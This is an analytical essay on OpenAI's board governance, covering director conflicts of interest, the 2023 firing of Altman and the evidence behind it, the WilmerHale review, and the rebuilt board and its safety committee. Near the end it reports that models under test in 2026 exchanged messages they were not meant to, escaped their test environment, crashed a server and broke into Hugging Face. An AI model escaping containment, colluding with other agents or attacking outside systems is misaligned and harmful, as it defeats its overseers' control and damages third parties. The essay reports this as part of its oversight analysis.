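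The idea was less strange than Zilis made it sound, since she also testified that people in the field expected electricity to become the main limit on building more powerful models. Brockman told the jury that the deal was a "non-binding" plan for future agreements. Altman said in his deposition that OpenAI had not yet done business with Helion but intended to if the technology worked.

So the risk to OpenAI may have been small. Because Zilis knew who owned Helion, she could be sceptical of what she heard, ask harder questions and vote no. D'Angelo and the others could not do any of this with the Startup Fund until they learned who owned it.

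### Zilis and Musk

Zilis also had an undisclosed interest. Her work for Musk was known, but the two had agreed to keep confidential that he was the father of her twins, born in 2021. In July 2022 Business Insider told her it was about to report this, and she testified that she told Altman and Brockman only then. Brockman said he learned it from the press. Both accounts could be right if her call and the story came close together.

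Zilis said she kept quiet because she didn't want to expose her children to the security risks of being publicly connected to Musk. That is a sympathetic reason, and a conflict policy should allow for it. It could have let her tell one outside lawyer in confidence, and the lawyer could have told the board that she had a close personal tie to Musk without mentioning the children. The annual reminder from a company officer didn't give her that option.

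The directors still needed to know about Zilis's tie to Musk. When Musk left the board in 2018, Zilis asked him in a text message whether he wanted her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI to keep information flowing. He said he did, and told her he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla. She became a director two years later. She testified that she did not discuss her work on the board with Musk.

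After the disclosure, the board considered whether Zilis could stay. According to Luciano-Adams, Brockman testified that other directors wanted her removed but that he and Altman voted to keep her because they trusted her to keep the conflict "under control". Removing a director took five of the board's nine votes, so even if Zilis voted for herself, at least two of the other six directors must have declined to remove her.

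Altman called keeping Zilis on the board "a close call". He testified that he had done so to try to stay on friendly terms with Musk, and that he also valued her advice. Keeping her partly because of the tie that created the conflict was risky, but the board did it knowingly. Zilis was responsible for the delay before July 2022, and nothing suggests that Altman or Brockman had known and kept it from the others.

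### Outside directors with AI businesses

Hoffman's conflict was never a secret, but his colleagues disagreed about how serious it was. In October 2022 messages that Heath published, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed Hoffman's role in founding Inflection. Sutskever felt "betrayed" and wrote that Hoffman had started a direct competitor while telling Sutskever he couldn't imagine him finding it objectionable.

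Altman was more forgiving. He thought Hoffman cared much more about OpenAI than about Inflection, and had made a careless decision because he liked the status of being a co-founder. He also credited Hoffman with helping to secure the first Microsoft deal. Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board made him useful in those negotiations, but it was also another conflict of interest. He stayed on OpenAI's board until early 2023.

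If Sutskever described Hoffman's view fairly, Hoffman sincerely saw no problem, and a yearly reminder does little for a director who sees none. The other directors had to decide where the limit was, and Toner testified that they did so in several discussions between the summer of 2022 and April 2023. They agreed that a director could not be closely involved with a company training its own advanced language models to compete with OpenAI's.

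D'Angelo's company, Quora, was on the permitted side of that line. Its chatbot app, Poe, used models made by OpenAI and by competitors, but Quora wasn't training its own. So Toner was surprised when Altman emailed the board in April 2023 to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that he should probably step down. After she objected, Brockman gave a different reason, saying that having D'Angelo as both a customer and a director was causing communication problems inside OpenAI.

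Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first. She later found out that Altman had either never done so or had only complained that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse, because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

That is her reading of their motives, but D'Angelo did have a conflict to discuss. As a director, he could have learned about OpenAI's prices or coming products before its other customers did, while also buying from its rivals. The board's standard covered companies that trained models but not companies that bought them. The directors could have extended it, or asked D'Angelo to leave the room for certain items. Removing him would have left three outside directors and three inside directors, ending the outsiders' majority a month before Hurd's departure did.

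Toner testified that Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Hurd's presidential campaign, and still expected Hurd to return to the board. A director who had taken that much from the chief executive would have found it hard to judge him impartially. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo told Altman that it seemed very inappropriate, and he did not go ahead. Toner took the idea as a sign of "total disregard for the board's independence", but the directors were able to stop it because Altman had raised it with them before giving Hurd any money.

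## How the outside directors checked what they were told in autumn 2023

By September 2023 the outside directors had learned of several things Altman had not told them, mostly through chance remarks or dinner conversations. That autumn two of his most senior colleagues, Sutskever and Murati, brought them a much longer list of complaints. The directors dismissed Altman about seven weeks after the first approach. Meanwhile, they talked constantly to one another and to Sutskever and Murati, but there is little sign that they questioned the other people who could have confirmed or denied what they heard.

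### From a phone call to a vote

Murati had been unhappy with Altman's management for at least a year. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a list of complaints dated 30 September 2022, which she apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and asked him to bring his concerns to her so that she didn't hear them from others.

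Murati also complained that Brockman, who reported to her, went around her to Altman whenever they disagreed. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey's Wall Street Journal article, Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. If that is right, Altman had pressed one of the directors' best potential sources to keep quiet. But the story may come mainly from Murati, whom thezvi suspected was a key source for the article.

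In late September 2023, Sutskever emailed Toner to ask whether she could talk the next day. The blogger lennxa quotes Hagey's account of what followed in *The Real Story Behind Sam Altman’s Firing From OpenAI*. The request was unusual because the two hardly spoke outside board meetings. On the phone, Sutskever hesitated before offering a hint: "You should talk to Mira more." Over the next few weeks, he and Murati, terrified that Altman would find out, spoke to each of the outside directors.

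Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year, waiting for a board that might agree to it. Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, drawing on a book about the crisis, reports that the outside directors told Sutskever they had at first worried he was a spy testing their loyalty. In his October 2025 deposition, Sutskever said that D'Angelo, or perhaps all three outside directors together, had asked him for screenshots to support what he had been telling them.

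On 16 November the three outside directors and Sutskever voted by video call. According to Field, all four signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman from the board.

The process took around 50 days from Sutskever's email. He could not remember when the directors asked him for screenshots, so it isn't clear for how many of those days they had his evidence.

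### The 52-page memo

Sutskever opened his memo by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying, undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He had already told the outside directors this in conversation. He testified that he wanted them to know about the behaviour and thought they should dismiss Altman. He sent them a separate memo criticising Brockman, which a judge later ordered him to give to Musk's lawyers, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025).

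Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to the outside directors because his discussions had been with them alone. If Altman had learned of those discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear." He sent the memo in a self-deleting email because he feared a leak. This made it harder for the directors to check his claims later, although copies survived and Musk's lawyers produced one at the deposition.

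Most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever thought he had probably shown her the finished memo, and he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it. So the only colleague likely to have caught a mistake had supplied most of the material herself.

OpenAI's lawyer, Eddy, asked him how he knew what he had written in parts of the memo. The table lists some of his answers and the people who could have said more.

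| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Who else would have known |
|---|---|---|
| Altman told Sutskever and the researcher Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run | First-hand | Pachocki |
| Altman misreported legal advice about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | From Murati, with screenshots | Jason Kwon |
| Altman retaliated subtly after Murati gave him feedback | From Murati | Diane Yoon, who had been in meetings with them |
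| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour | From Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive | Lightcap |
| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | From Murati | Brockman |

Sutskever had not checked these claims with Kwon, Yoon, Lightcap or Brockman. When Eddy asked why he hadn't gone to Brockman about Stripe, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had fully believed what Murati told him.

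This weakness affects some claims more than others. Murati could give the directors a first-hand account of her own meetings with Altman. She had no first-hand knowledge of what happened at Y Combinator, and that story had passed through at least two people by the time Sutskever wrote it down. Sutskever knew the claim about Pachocki best. Thezvi writes that Altman had promised both men they could set the direction of research. That would be bad management, but a chief executive who dislikes saying no can make incompatible promises without intending to deceive anyone.

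The memo also contained complaints that had little to do with honesty. In one section Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting conditions set by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Amodei had once wanted to take charge of all OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. This complaint would have been little help to a director deciding whether to believe Altman about safety reviews.

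Sutskever suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he named another colleague, Peter Welinder, as a witness. He told Eddy he didn't know whether anyone had followed up on the first two suggestions, and that as far as he knew nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder. He could not recall any discussion with the other directors about interviewing the people he had named.

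Someone may still have asked. The outside directors had conversations without Altman, and according to the Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that one of their concerns came from what OpenAI's senior leaders were telling them. But she may have meant only Murati and Sutskever.

Sutskever said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He said secondhand knowledge could be useful but should lead to further investigation.

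Sutskever probably had enough time to investigate. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he told the jury he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Over a year he could easily have asked Kwon or Lightcap a question. Fear better explains why he didn't, since anyone he asked might have told Altman.

### How much the decision rested on the memo

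The directors' case rested only partly on Murati's screenshots. In deposition extracts that Heath published, McCauley agreed that the ChatGPT launch and the three disputes about safety reviews had contributed to the firing, as had Altman's alleged misreporting of her opinion of Toner and his "foot-dragging" over adding an AI safety expert to the board.

McCauley connected only one of the six, the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, with screenshots. The outside directors had learned of the missing notice about ChatGPT, the unapproved enhancements and the test in India before Sutskever called Toner, or at least without his memo. They had seen the argument over new directors themselves. The board had considered four AI safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, while Toner recalled that Altman generally proposed people with more of a commercial start-up background.

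A lawyer chose those six incidents and put them to McCauley in leading questions, so she might have listed different ones herself. Still, the directors would have had most of the same grievances without the memo. Murati and Sutskever added evidence that Altman's closest colleagues had the same trouble with him. According to Field, Toner testified that their concerns had materially advanced the board's own.

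### What McCauley had said about Toner

The directors did their best checking when the claim was about one of them.

In October 2023, Toner published a research paper that Altman objected to. Sutskever also disliked it. He remembered it as praising Anthropic, and said it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it. Sutskever and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner has said matters came to a head after the paper.

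According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board. McCauley's vote could have decided whether Toner stayed, so it mattered whether she had said this.

To check the claim, someone who had heard it only had to mention it to McCauley, who denied it. The directors didn't need staff, lawyers or technical knowledge, but they did need to talk to each other without Altman. In the passage lennxa quotes, Hagey writes that the outside directors caught Altman in an especially egregious lie only because they were in daily contact. Thezvi's summary identifies this claim as that lie.

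Even in this case, comparing notes could not settle what McCauley had told Altman. She denied making the remark, but no one else witnessed their private conversation. Altman might have taken a polite or ambiguous comment as agreement, and OpenAI's spokesperson said he remembered the conversations differently. But he reportedly offered to apologise for misrepresenting directors' views, which would be odd if he thought he had reported them accurately, and McCauley has maintained her denial under oath. Altman most likely at least overstated what she had told him, on a question that affected control of the board.

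The episode resembles what Murati said she had experienced as an executive. Khaleej Times reported from the trial that she worried Altman would tell one colleague something and then tell someone else "completely the opposite". People can discover this only by talking to each other. Directors who heard about the company mainly from Altman, and met mainly in meetings he attended, had few chances to notice it before autumn 2023.

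### Lawyers, secrecy and speed

Toner said on The TED AI Show that the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers what they were planning. They believed that if Altman suspected it, he would do everything he could to undermine them before they could act.

It isn't clear who those lawyers were. OpenAI later confirmed that the old board had "advisors", but didn't name them or describe their advice. The charity's legal bill for 2023 was tiny, so another party may have paid for most of the work. The directors could hardly have consulted the company's own legal department, because its alleged advice about GPT-4 Turbo was part of the dispute.

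McCauley's testimony helps explain why they didn't put their concerns to Altman first. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to the Piedmont Exedra. If the directors no longer believed his explanations, another one would have been of little use to them. She also said doubts about the board's oversight were growing at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". That was a reason not to leave the problem for another year.

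The four directors had another reason to hurry. They needed a majority of the six-member board, so the attempt would have failed if any one of them had changed their mind. There was a real risk that Sutskever would. He had recently supported removing Toner, and within days of the firing he signed a letter calling for Altman's return.

Sutskever has since said that the process was rushed, and he blamed the directors' inexperience in board matters. That may be part of the reason, but experienced directors with the same four votes would also have had to decide whether each extra interview was worth the risk of a leak. Asking Brockman about Stripe would have been reckless. Talking to McGrew or Ryder, whom Sutskever had recommended, seems much more likely to have been worth the risk, as does having an outside lawyer call a former employee.

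Secrecy also prevented the directors from learning how the staff would react. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected employees "to feel strongly either way". More than 750 employees then threatened to leave, and their letter included complaints about both the process and the result.

Murati's name was first on the letter. According to thezvi, the directors had counted on her support but hadn't told her why they were dismissing Altman when they asked her to replace him. It also says they stayed quiet in public largely to protect her as a source. In the early hours of Monday 20 November, she texted Altman that the board had explained all its reasons to her. In testimony that Field quotes, Toner said Murati had waited to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

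Murati may have decided that losing most of the staff was worse than keeping Altman. Her change of sides shows the risk of relying so heavily on one witness. The directors could not publish her screenshots without exposing her, and she would not tell her colleagues what she had told the board. If the directors had confirmed even two or three of her claims with someone else, they would have had something to show the employees who were demanding an explanation.

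### The reason the directors gave

The directors have given much the same reason ever since they fired Altman. In their announcement, which the unsigned site Neuron Makers quotes, they said his lack of candour was "hindering [the board's] ability to exercise its responsibilities". Two days later they said his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. When she resigned, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision had been "about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and that she and her colleagues had not been trying to slow OpenAI down. According to Fortune (2023), she told the Wall Street Journal that December that the goal had been to make OpenAI stronger and better able to achieve its mission.

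At the trial, Toner again said there had been no single cause. She described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman rejected this when he testified the following week, saying he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

Eddy hinted at a different motive when she asked Sutskever about Toner's links, through Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky, to the founders of Anthropic. Sutskever testified that during the weekend after the firing, the board held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He didn't know which side had approached the other. He recalled Toner as the director most supportive of the merger, and said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised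 practical obstacles.

The Anthropic proposal is a weak explanation for the firing, though OpenAI's staff would understandably have found it alarming. By Sutskever's account, the proposal came up after Altman had gone, when the board was looking for a way out of a crisis. Sutskever had voted for the removal and supplied much of the case for it, but he was "very unhappy" about the proposal, so he, at least, did not fire Altman in order to hand the company to Anthropic.

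### The WilmerHale review

When Altman returned, OpenAI promised an independent review. According to messages from Altman and Taylor, Altman first said that Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo would oversee it. In the end, only Taylor and Summers sat on the committee that oversaw it, which kept D'Angelo from supervising an inquiry into his own decision. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and hired WilmerHale on 8 December 2023.

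The firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, including with former directors, executives and the old board's advisers. OpenAI announced the results on 8 March 2024. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, described this as an attempt to end the crisis.

OpenAI said in its summary that a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman led to his removal. WilmerHale ruled out the causes Taylor later listed in his reply to Toner, including worries about safety and how fast OpenAI was moving. The directors had thought that removing Altman would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company.

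WilmerHale was more critical of the directors' process. It found that they had acted on an "abridged timeframe" and had not warned the people and companies with most at stake, made "a full inquiry" or given Altman a chance to answer their complaints. The directors' announcement had called their work "a deliberative review process". Sutskever's testimony supports WilmerHale on this point. Several weeks of private conversations may well have been deliberative, but a review would normally include asking the people named in the complaints.

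WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had described their decision and reasons accurately when they announced the firing. This means that they acted because they thought Altman had not been candid, but it doesn't settle whether they were right. The firm's conclusion that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" doesn't contradict this, because a board can have good reason to replace a chief executive whose conduct doesn't oblige it to. WilmerHale accepted that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion".

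OpenAI did not explain in the summary what had destroyed the trust. OpenAI mentioned neither the ChatGPT launch nor the Startup Fund, and didn't say whether Altman had misreported McCauley's view of Toner or the legal department's advice. WilmerHale had the documents and access to investigate all of these. OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that the old board acted in good faith and that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust".

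McCauley said in her deposition, which Heath quotes, that Altman had proposed Taylor as a director before the crisis and that she worried Taylor could not be impartial about Altman. She recalled, with some hesitation, that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor for a seat and that Taylor himself may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers. None of this shows that Taylor influenced the findings, but because outsiders could not read the report, a committee with no prior ties to Altman would have been easier to trust.

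OpenAI still had not released the report in February 2026, when Musk asked the judge to keep the review's findings from the jury. According to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), his lawyers argued that OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary while limiting their ability to examine the review's scope and independence. His complaint about the summary was reasonable, even though he had an obvious interest in excluding a review that favoured Altman. Jurors would have had to trust the law firm's conclusions without seeing the evidence.

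## Whether a larger, paid and better-staffed board would have known more

OpenAI's board had at least nine members during most of the episodes that its former directors complain about. Those episodes include Altman taking ownership of the Startup Fund in 2021, Microsoft's test in India and the ChatGPT launch in 2022, and the wrong count of GPT-4 approvals that winter. Only the GPT-4 Turbo dispute happened when the board had six members.

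This makes it hard to blame the directors' ignorance on the departures of 2023. Other explanations are that Altman withheld information, that nobody had written down what management had to report, that the directors had too little experience, and that their dependence on staff and investors kept them from using their powers. Several of these could be true at once, but each would call for a different remedy.

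### More people, hours and pay

One argument is that directors notice problems by spending time on an organisation. OpenAI had few outside directors, each with perhaps three hours a week, so on this view they missed things that a larger board with more time would have caught. Patricia Lenkov, who runs an executive search firm, made a related argument about the three-person board that followed the crisis. She said in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board and what the company needs* (MacLellan, 2023) that a board needs several voices to supply counterpoints and avoid groupthink.

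Lack of time was probably not the main reason the directors missed things. They didn't know that a chatbot was about to open to the public, that Altman owned a fund, or that reviewers had approved only one of three features. Each of these facts would have fitted in an email. If time had been the main problem, the directors should mostly have missed things that take a long time to understand, such as the terms of a financing.

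Extra directors might still have helped, because a board that gets its news by chance, at dinners or from employees, will hear more if more directors are having those conversations.

How often the directors talked to each other seems to have mattered more than how many there were. The three who remained in autumn 2023 were in daily contact, which is how they caught the claim about McCauley's view of Toner.

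The case for paying directors is weaker still. There is no sign that Zilis or Hurd, the two outside directors who received money in 2022, knew about ChatGPT before the launch. Two people are a very small sample, but pay can improve a board's information only by buying more of the directors' time or attracting different directors, and neither would have gotten them that email.

### What the chief executive left out

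If the main problem was what Altman left out or got wrong, adding more directors who relied on him for information would have changed little. The directors learned the truth from Twitter, employees and one another, which supports the view that this was the main problem.

Altman did not keep everything awkward from the board. He told other directors that he planned to donate to Hurd's campaign, and the board saw GPT-4 months before its release. Carelessness explains this mixed record about as well as secrecy does, at least for ChatGPT, since Brockman and Sutskever were also on the board and apparently didn't mention the launch either. The outside directors also had a majority until the end of May 2023 and could have required someone other than Altman to report to them.

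Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, argued on principle that a board can't accept a chief executive who fails to give it complete and reliable information. He told the jury that misinformation about safety reviews was especially serious because AI safety was a core part of OpenAI's mission, the Piedmont Exedra reported.

Most directors would agree with that standard, but it gives them no way to discover that their information is incomplete. OpenAI's outside directors became convinced that theirs was incomplete only after months of chance discoveries and with the help of two unhappy executives. They then did roughly what Schizer recommends, and two of the three lost their seats.

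### Rules and experience

Missing rules could explain why management didn't tell the board about ChatGPT before its launch, since no known rule required notice. They are a weaker explanation for reporting failures where rules did exist. OpenAI had a conflict-of-interest policy and reminded directors of it every year, but D'Angelo still had to ask who owned the Startup Fund. The Deployment Safety Board had agreed thresholds and a review procedure, but directors still received an incorrect count of its approvals.

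A defender of this explanation could reply that these were the wrong rules, since neither is known to have required anyone to send the outside directors the underlying documents. That is fair, but it narrows the explanation a good deal, because OpenAI had plenty of other rules and the useful one would specify who sends what to whom.

Board advisers were more interested in experience. Greg Lau, who leads a board advisory practice, told MacLellan that OpenAI needed directors with a deeper understanding of AI. Lenkov wanted legal, cybersecurity and governance expertise. The argument is that a board needs directors who have supervised a large company and know which reports to demand, because novices don't know what they are missing.

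Hoffman's case is the best evidence against blaming inexperience for what the board didn't know. He knew large technology companies well and was an OpenAI director both when ChatGPT launched and when Microsoft ran its test in India. Nothing in the public evidence suggests that he knew about either in advance or had set up regular reports. D'Angelo, another experienced technology executive, was also a director at both times. Inexperience better explains how the directors handled the firing than what they didn't know in 2022.

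The kind of experience a board lacks also matters. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried about the directors who joined after the crisis because they did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who had left.

### A power too expensive to use

The directors could legally dismiss Altman, but they could not replace the employees who might follow him or the investors who paid for the computers. A chief executive has less reason to keep the board informed if it cannot fire him without seriously damaging the company.

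The board's dependence explains very well why Altman was back within days of the firing, but not why the directors lacked information. They don't seem to have known how dependent they were, and fear of a staff revolt they didn't foresee can't have stopped them from asking questions. Altman may have had a better idea of the staff's loyalty, but no reported evidence connects this knowledge to what he told the board.

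Toner and McCauley made the broadest version of this argument in an article for The Economist on 26 May 2024. They stood by the firing, and said that Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff were bad signs for OpenAI's experiment in governing itself, according to Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*. Business Insider summarised their conclusion as a call for governments to regulate AI companies, which can't be trusted to govern themselves. Their argument seems to run as follows:

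1. OpenAI gave a nonprofit board legal control so that the mission would come before profit.
2. When the directors used that control, they came into conflict with people who had a great deal of money at stake in the company's growth.
3. The directors lost, although they had the law on their side.
4. Other companies will face the same pressure, so somebody outside them has to enforce the rules.

Without outside oversight, they wrote in a passage quoted by Time (2024), self-regulation "will end up unenforceable", especially under "immense profit incentives".

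The step from one failed firing to every AI company is a long one. OpenAI's directors acted in a hurry and gave staff almost no explanation, so a board that had gathered more evidence and made its case in public might have survived. But the article raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to fix the board with more hours or better reports. A perfectly informed board would have faced the same employees and the same investors. (Regulators would need reliable information too. OODA Loop reports that Toner has separately recommended audits of AI companies and a system for reporting incidents, like the one that follows plane crashes.)

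Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine four days later. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) called it a week of "dueling op-eds". Taylor and Summers agreed that AI needs effective regulation and differed mainly over Altman. They praised his openness and called him "consistently collegial with his management team".

Their nearly daily contact with the company is more informative than the praise. The new board started with three members, half as many as the board that fired Altman, and had hardly ever been smaller. If Taylor and Summers were well informed, it was because they were in touch with the company so often. But they may not have been, since an incomplete account can seem forthcoming to the person hearing it. The old directors had presumably been satisfied when Altman told them about three approvals.

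### Nine members again

OpenAI's board had nine members again by the end of 2024. The latest figures in the table come from the charity's tax return for that year, which OpenAI signed in November 2025.

| | January 2023 | June 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting directors | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Outside directors | 6 | 3 | 8 |
| Estimated weekly hours of all outside directors | 18 | 9 | 40 |
| Usual pay for an outside director serving all year | $0 | $0 | $140,000 |
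| People the charity employed during the year | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The 40 hours come from an estimate of five hours a week for each outside director, which looks as much like a standard entry as the earlier three. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the board's safety committee, is also listed at five hours. His committee spent 90 days in 2024 developing recommendations on subjects such as security and transparency, which may well have taken more than five hours a week.

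D'Angelo, Taylor and Susan Desmond-Hellmann each received $140,000, or roughly $540 an hour at five hours a week, and Summers received slightly more. The eight outside directors received about $971,000 in total, all of it from related companies, so the business they supervise now pays their fees.

The rebuilt board was larger and better paid, but not visibly better staffed. The charity's own staff did not grow, and its only employee in 2024 was apparently Clark, the secretary and treasurer, who still did most of his work for the companies. The charity reported no legal fees, though a company could have paid for the board's lawyers.

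The conflict-of-interest procedures improved more clearly. Directors and officers must now fill in a disclosure form every year, and an Audit Committee of independent directors oversees the policy. In 2021, OpenAI described only a yearly reminder from the secretary. A form that asked which outside organisations each person controls would probably have revealed the Startup Fund, but OpenAI's return doesn't list the form's questions.

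The new members also filled some of the gaps the advisers had pointed out. Kolter heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, once led the US military's Cyber Command.

Summers resigned from the board in November 2025 after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein (Metz, 2025, *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties*). By September 2026 the board had ten directors, and Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, found that six of them had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo's Quora is an OpenAI customer, and Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. The two newest directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, lead the banks Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. In April 2023, Altman thought such a tie was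 reason enough for D'Angelo to step down. The current ties are at least public, so other directors can allow for them.

### Why the two boards are hard to compare

The rebuilt board differs from the old one in more than size, hours and pay. It was formed as part of the deal for Altman's return, and Fortune (2023) described it as "more favorable" to him. After the firing, he also had a strong reason to tell the new directors more, whoever they were.

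Outsiders were also watching OpenAI more closely. Delaware's attorney general began reviewing its restructuring plans in October 2024, and Musk's lawsuit forced the company to hand over internal messages. By the time of the trial, the business was valued at $852 billion, according to KTVU, more than ten times its value when the old directors fired Altman. California can now fine an AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published safety framework. Any of these changes could have improved the directors' information even if the board had not grown.

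The public also knows more about what the old board missed, because its members fell out with Altman, lost their seats and then testified. The rebuilt board has had no such falling-out, and its safety committee keeps its proceedings confidential, so the lack of similar stories since 2023 is only weak evidence that the directors now miss less.

Schizer testified that under both boards the charity gave up significant value without properly evaluating what it received in return, first in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and again in the 2025 restructuring. If he is right, the larger and better-paid board repeated the earlier board's mistake. But Delaware's attorney general hired an independent financial adviser to study the restructuring and did not object to it.

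### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California attached conditions when they let the restructuring go ahead in October 2025. Several of them concern what the charity's directors can learn or do, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

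- The Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the charity's board. It can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board, but can attend all its meetings and receives the information regularly shared with its members, plus anything else they get about safety.
- The company must give the charity the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the charity's board decides.
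- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not what shareholders would earn.
- Most of the company's directors must be independent, and only independent directors can sit on its audit, pay and nominating committees.
- The company must report publicly on its mission every year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California's attorney general each quarter.

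These terms deal with the missing rules more directly than anything OpenAI had in 2022. However, the condition on information entitles Kolter, the chair, only to what the company's board gets. If management doesn't tell that board about a test or a launch, as happened to the outside directors with ChatGPT, the condition doesn't require it to tell him either.

The two boards also consist of almost the same people. In September 2026, Kolter was the only one of the charity's ten directors who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreement with California required at least one more such director within a year of the restructuring. OpenAI therefore had until late October, and by early September it had not named anyone.

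The condition about staff is unusually generous, since the charity's directors make the final decision on what they reasonably need. In *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel may have one of the most*, O'Brien (2025) reports that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee if it could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin signed the Not For Private Gain report, which found no public evidence that the charity had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The charity had hired people to make grants. Calvin is hardly neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed him during the Musk case, but OpenAI could easily answer the point by naming the staff. If there are none, the directors are mostly responsible, because they have the right to demand them.

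### What the safety committee has learned

The best evidence that the rebuilt board knows more is Kolter's testimony about model releases. He declined to say in his interview with O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a model, but he testified under oath in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice. He also testified that "many other times" its requests for more information before a final review had delayed a model in practice. He said the company had not pushed back.

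Kolter is a director of an organisation that was on trial, and his published testimony doesn't give the models, the dates or the reasons. Still, he described a routine check that the old board apparently never had. His committee can make management wait until it provides the data, which gives management a good reason to do so. The committee can do this with four part-time members, so this power probably matters more than the board's size or pay.

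The power is most useful when the company wants to release something. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was still testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain pieced together the warning signs from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports:

- In May, staff noticed that AI agents meant to work separately were exchanging messages, but did not grasp what it meant.
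- On 27 June, the company's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests and advised that stopping them "was not required".
- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI fixed the problem and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.
- After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only once Hugging Face had made the attack public.

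Management could not have told the directors about the attack before learning of it. The directors could have heard about the earlier signs, which fell within the committee's remit because that remit covers developing models as well as releasing them. No public evidence shows whether anyone told them. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

The committee's role in other decisions is also unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI paused much of the work on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities, but the critics don't say in their report whether the committee asked for the pause or heard about it later. They also could not establish whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. They have asked OpenAI to explain in its first annual report on the mission how it kept the committee informed as each incident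 came to light. OpenAI had not published that report by early September.
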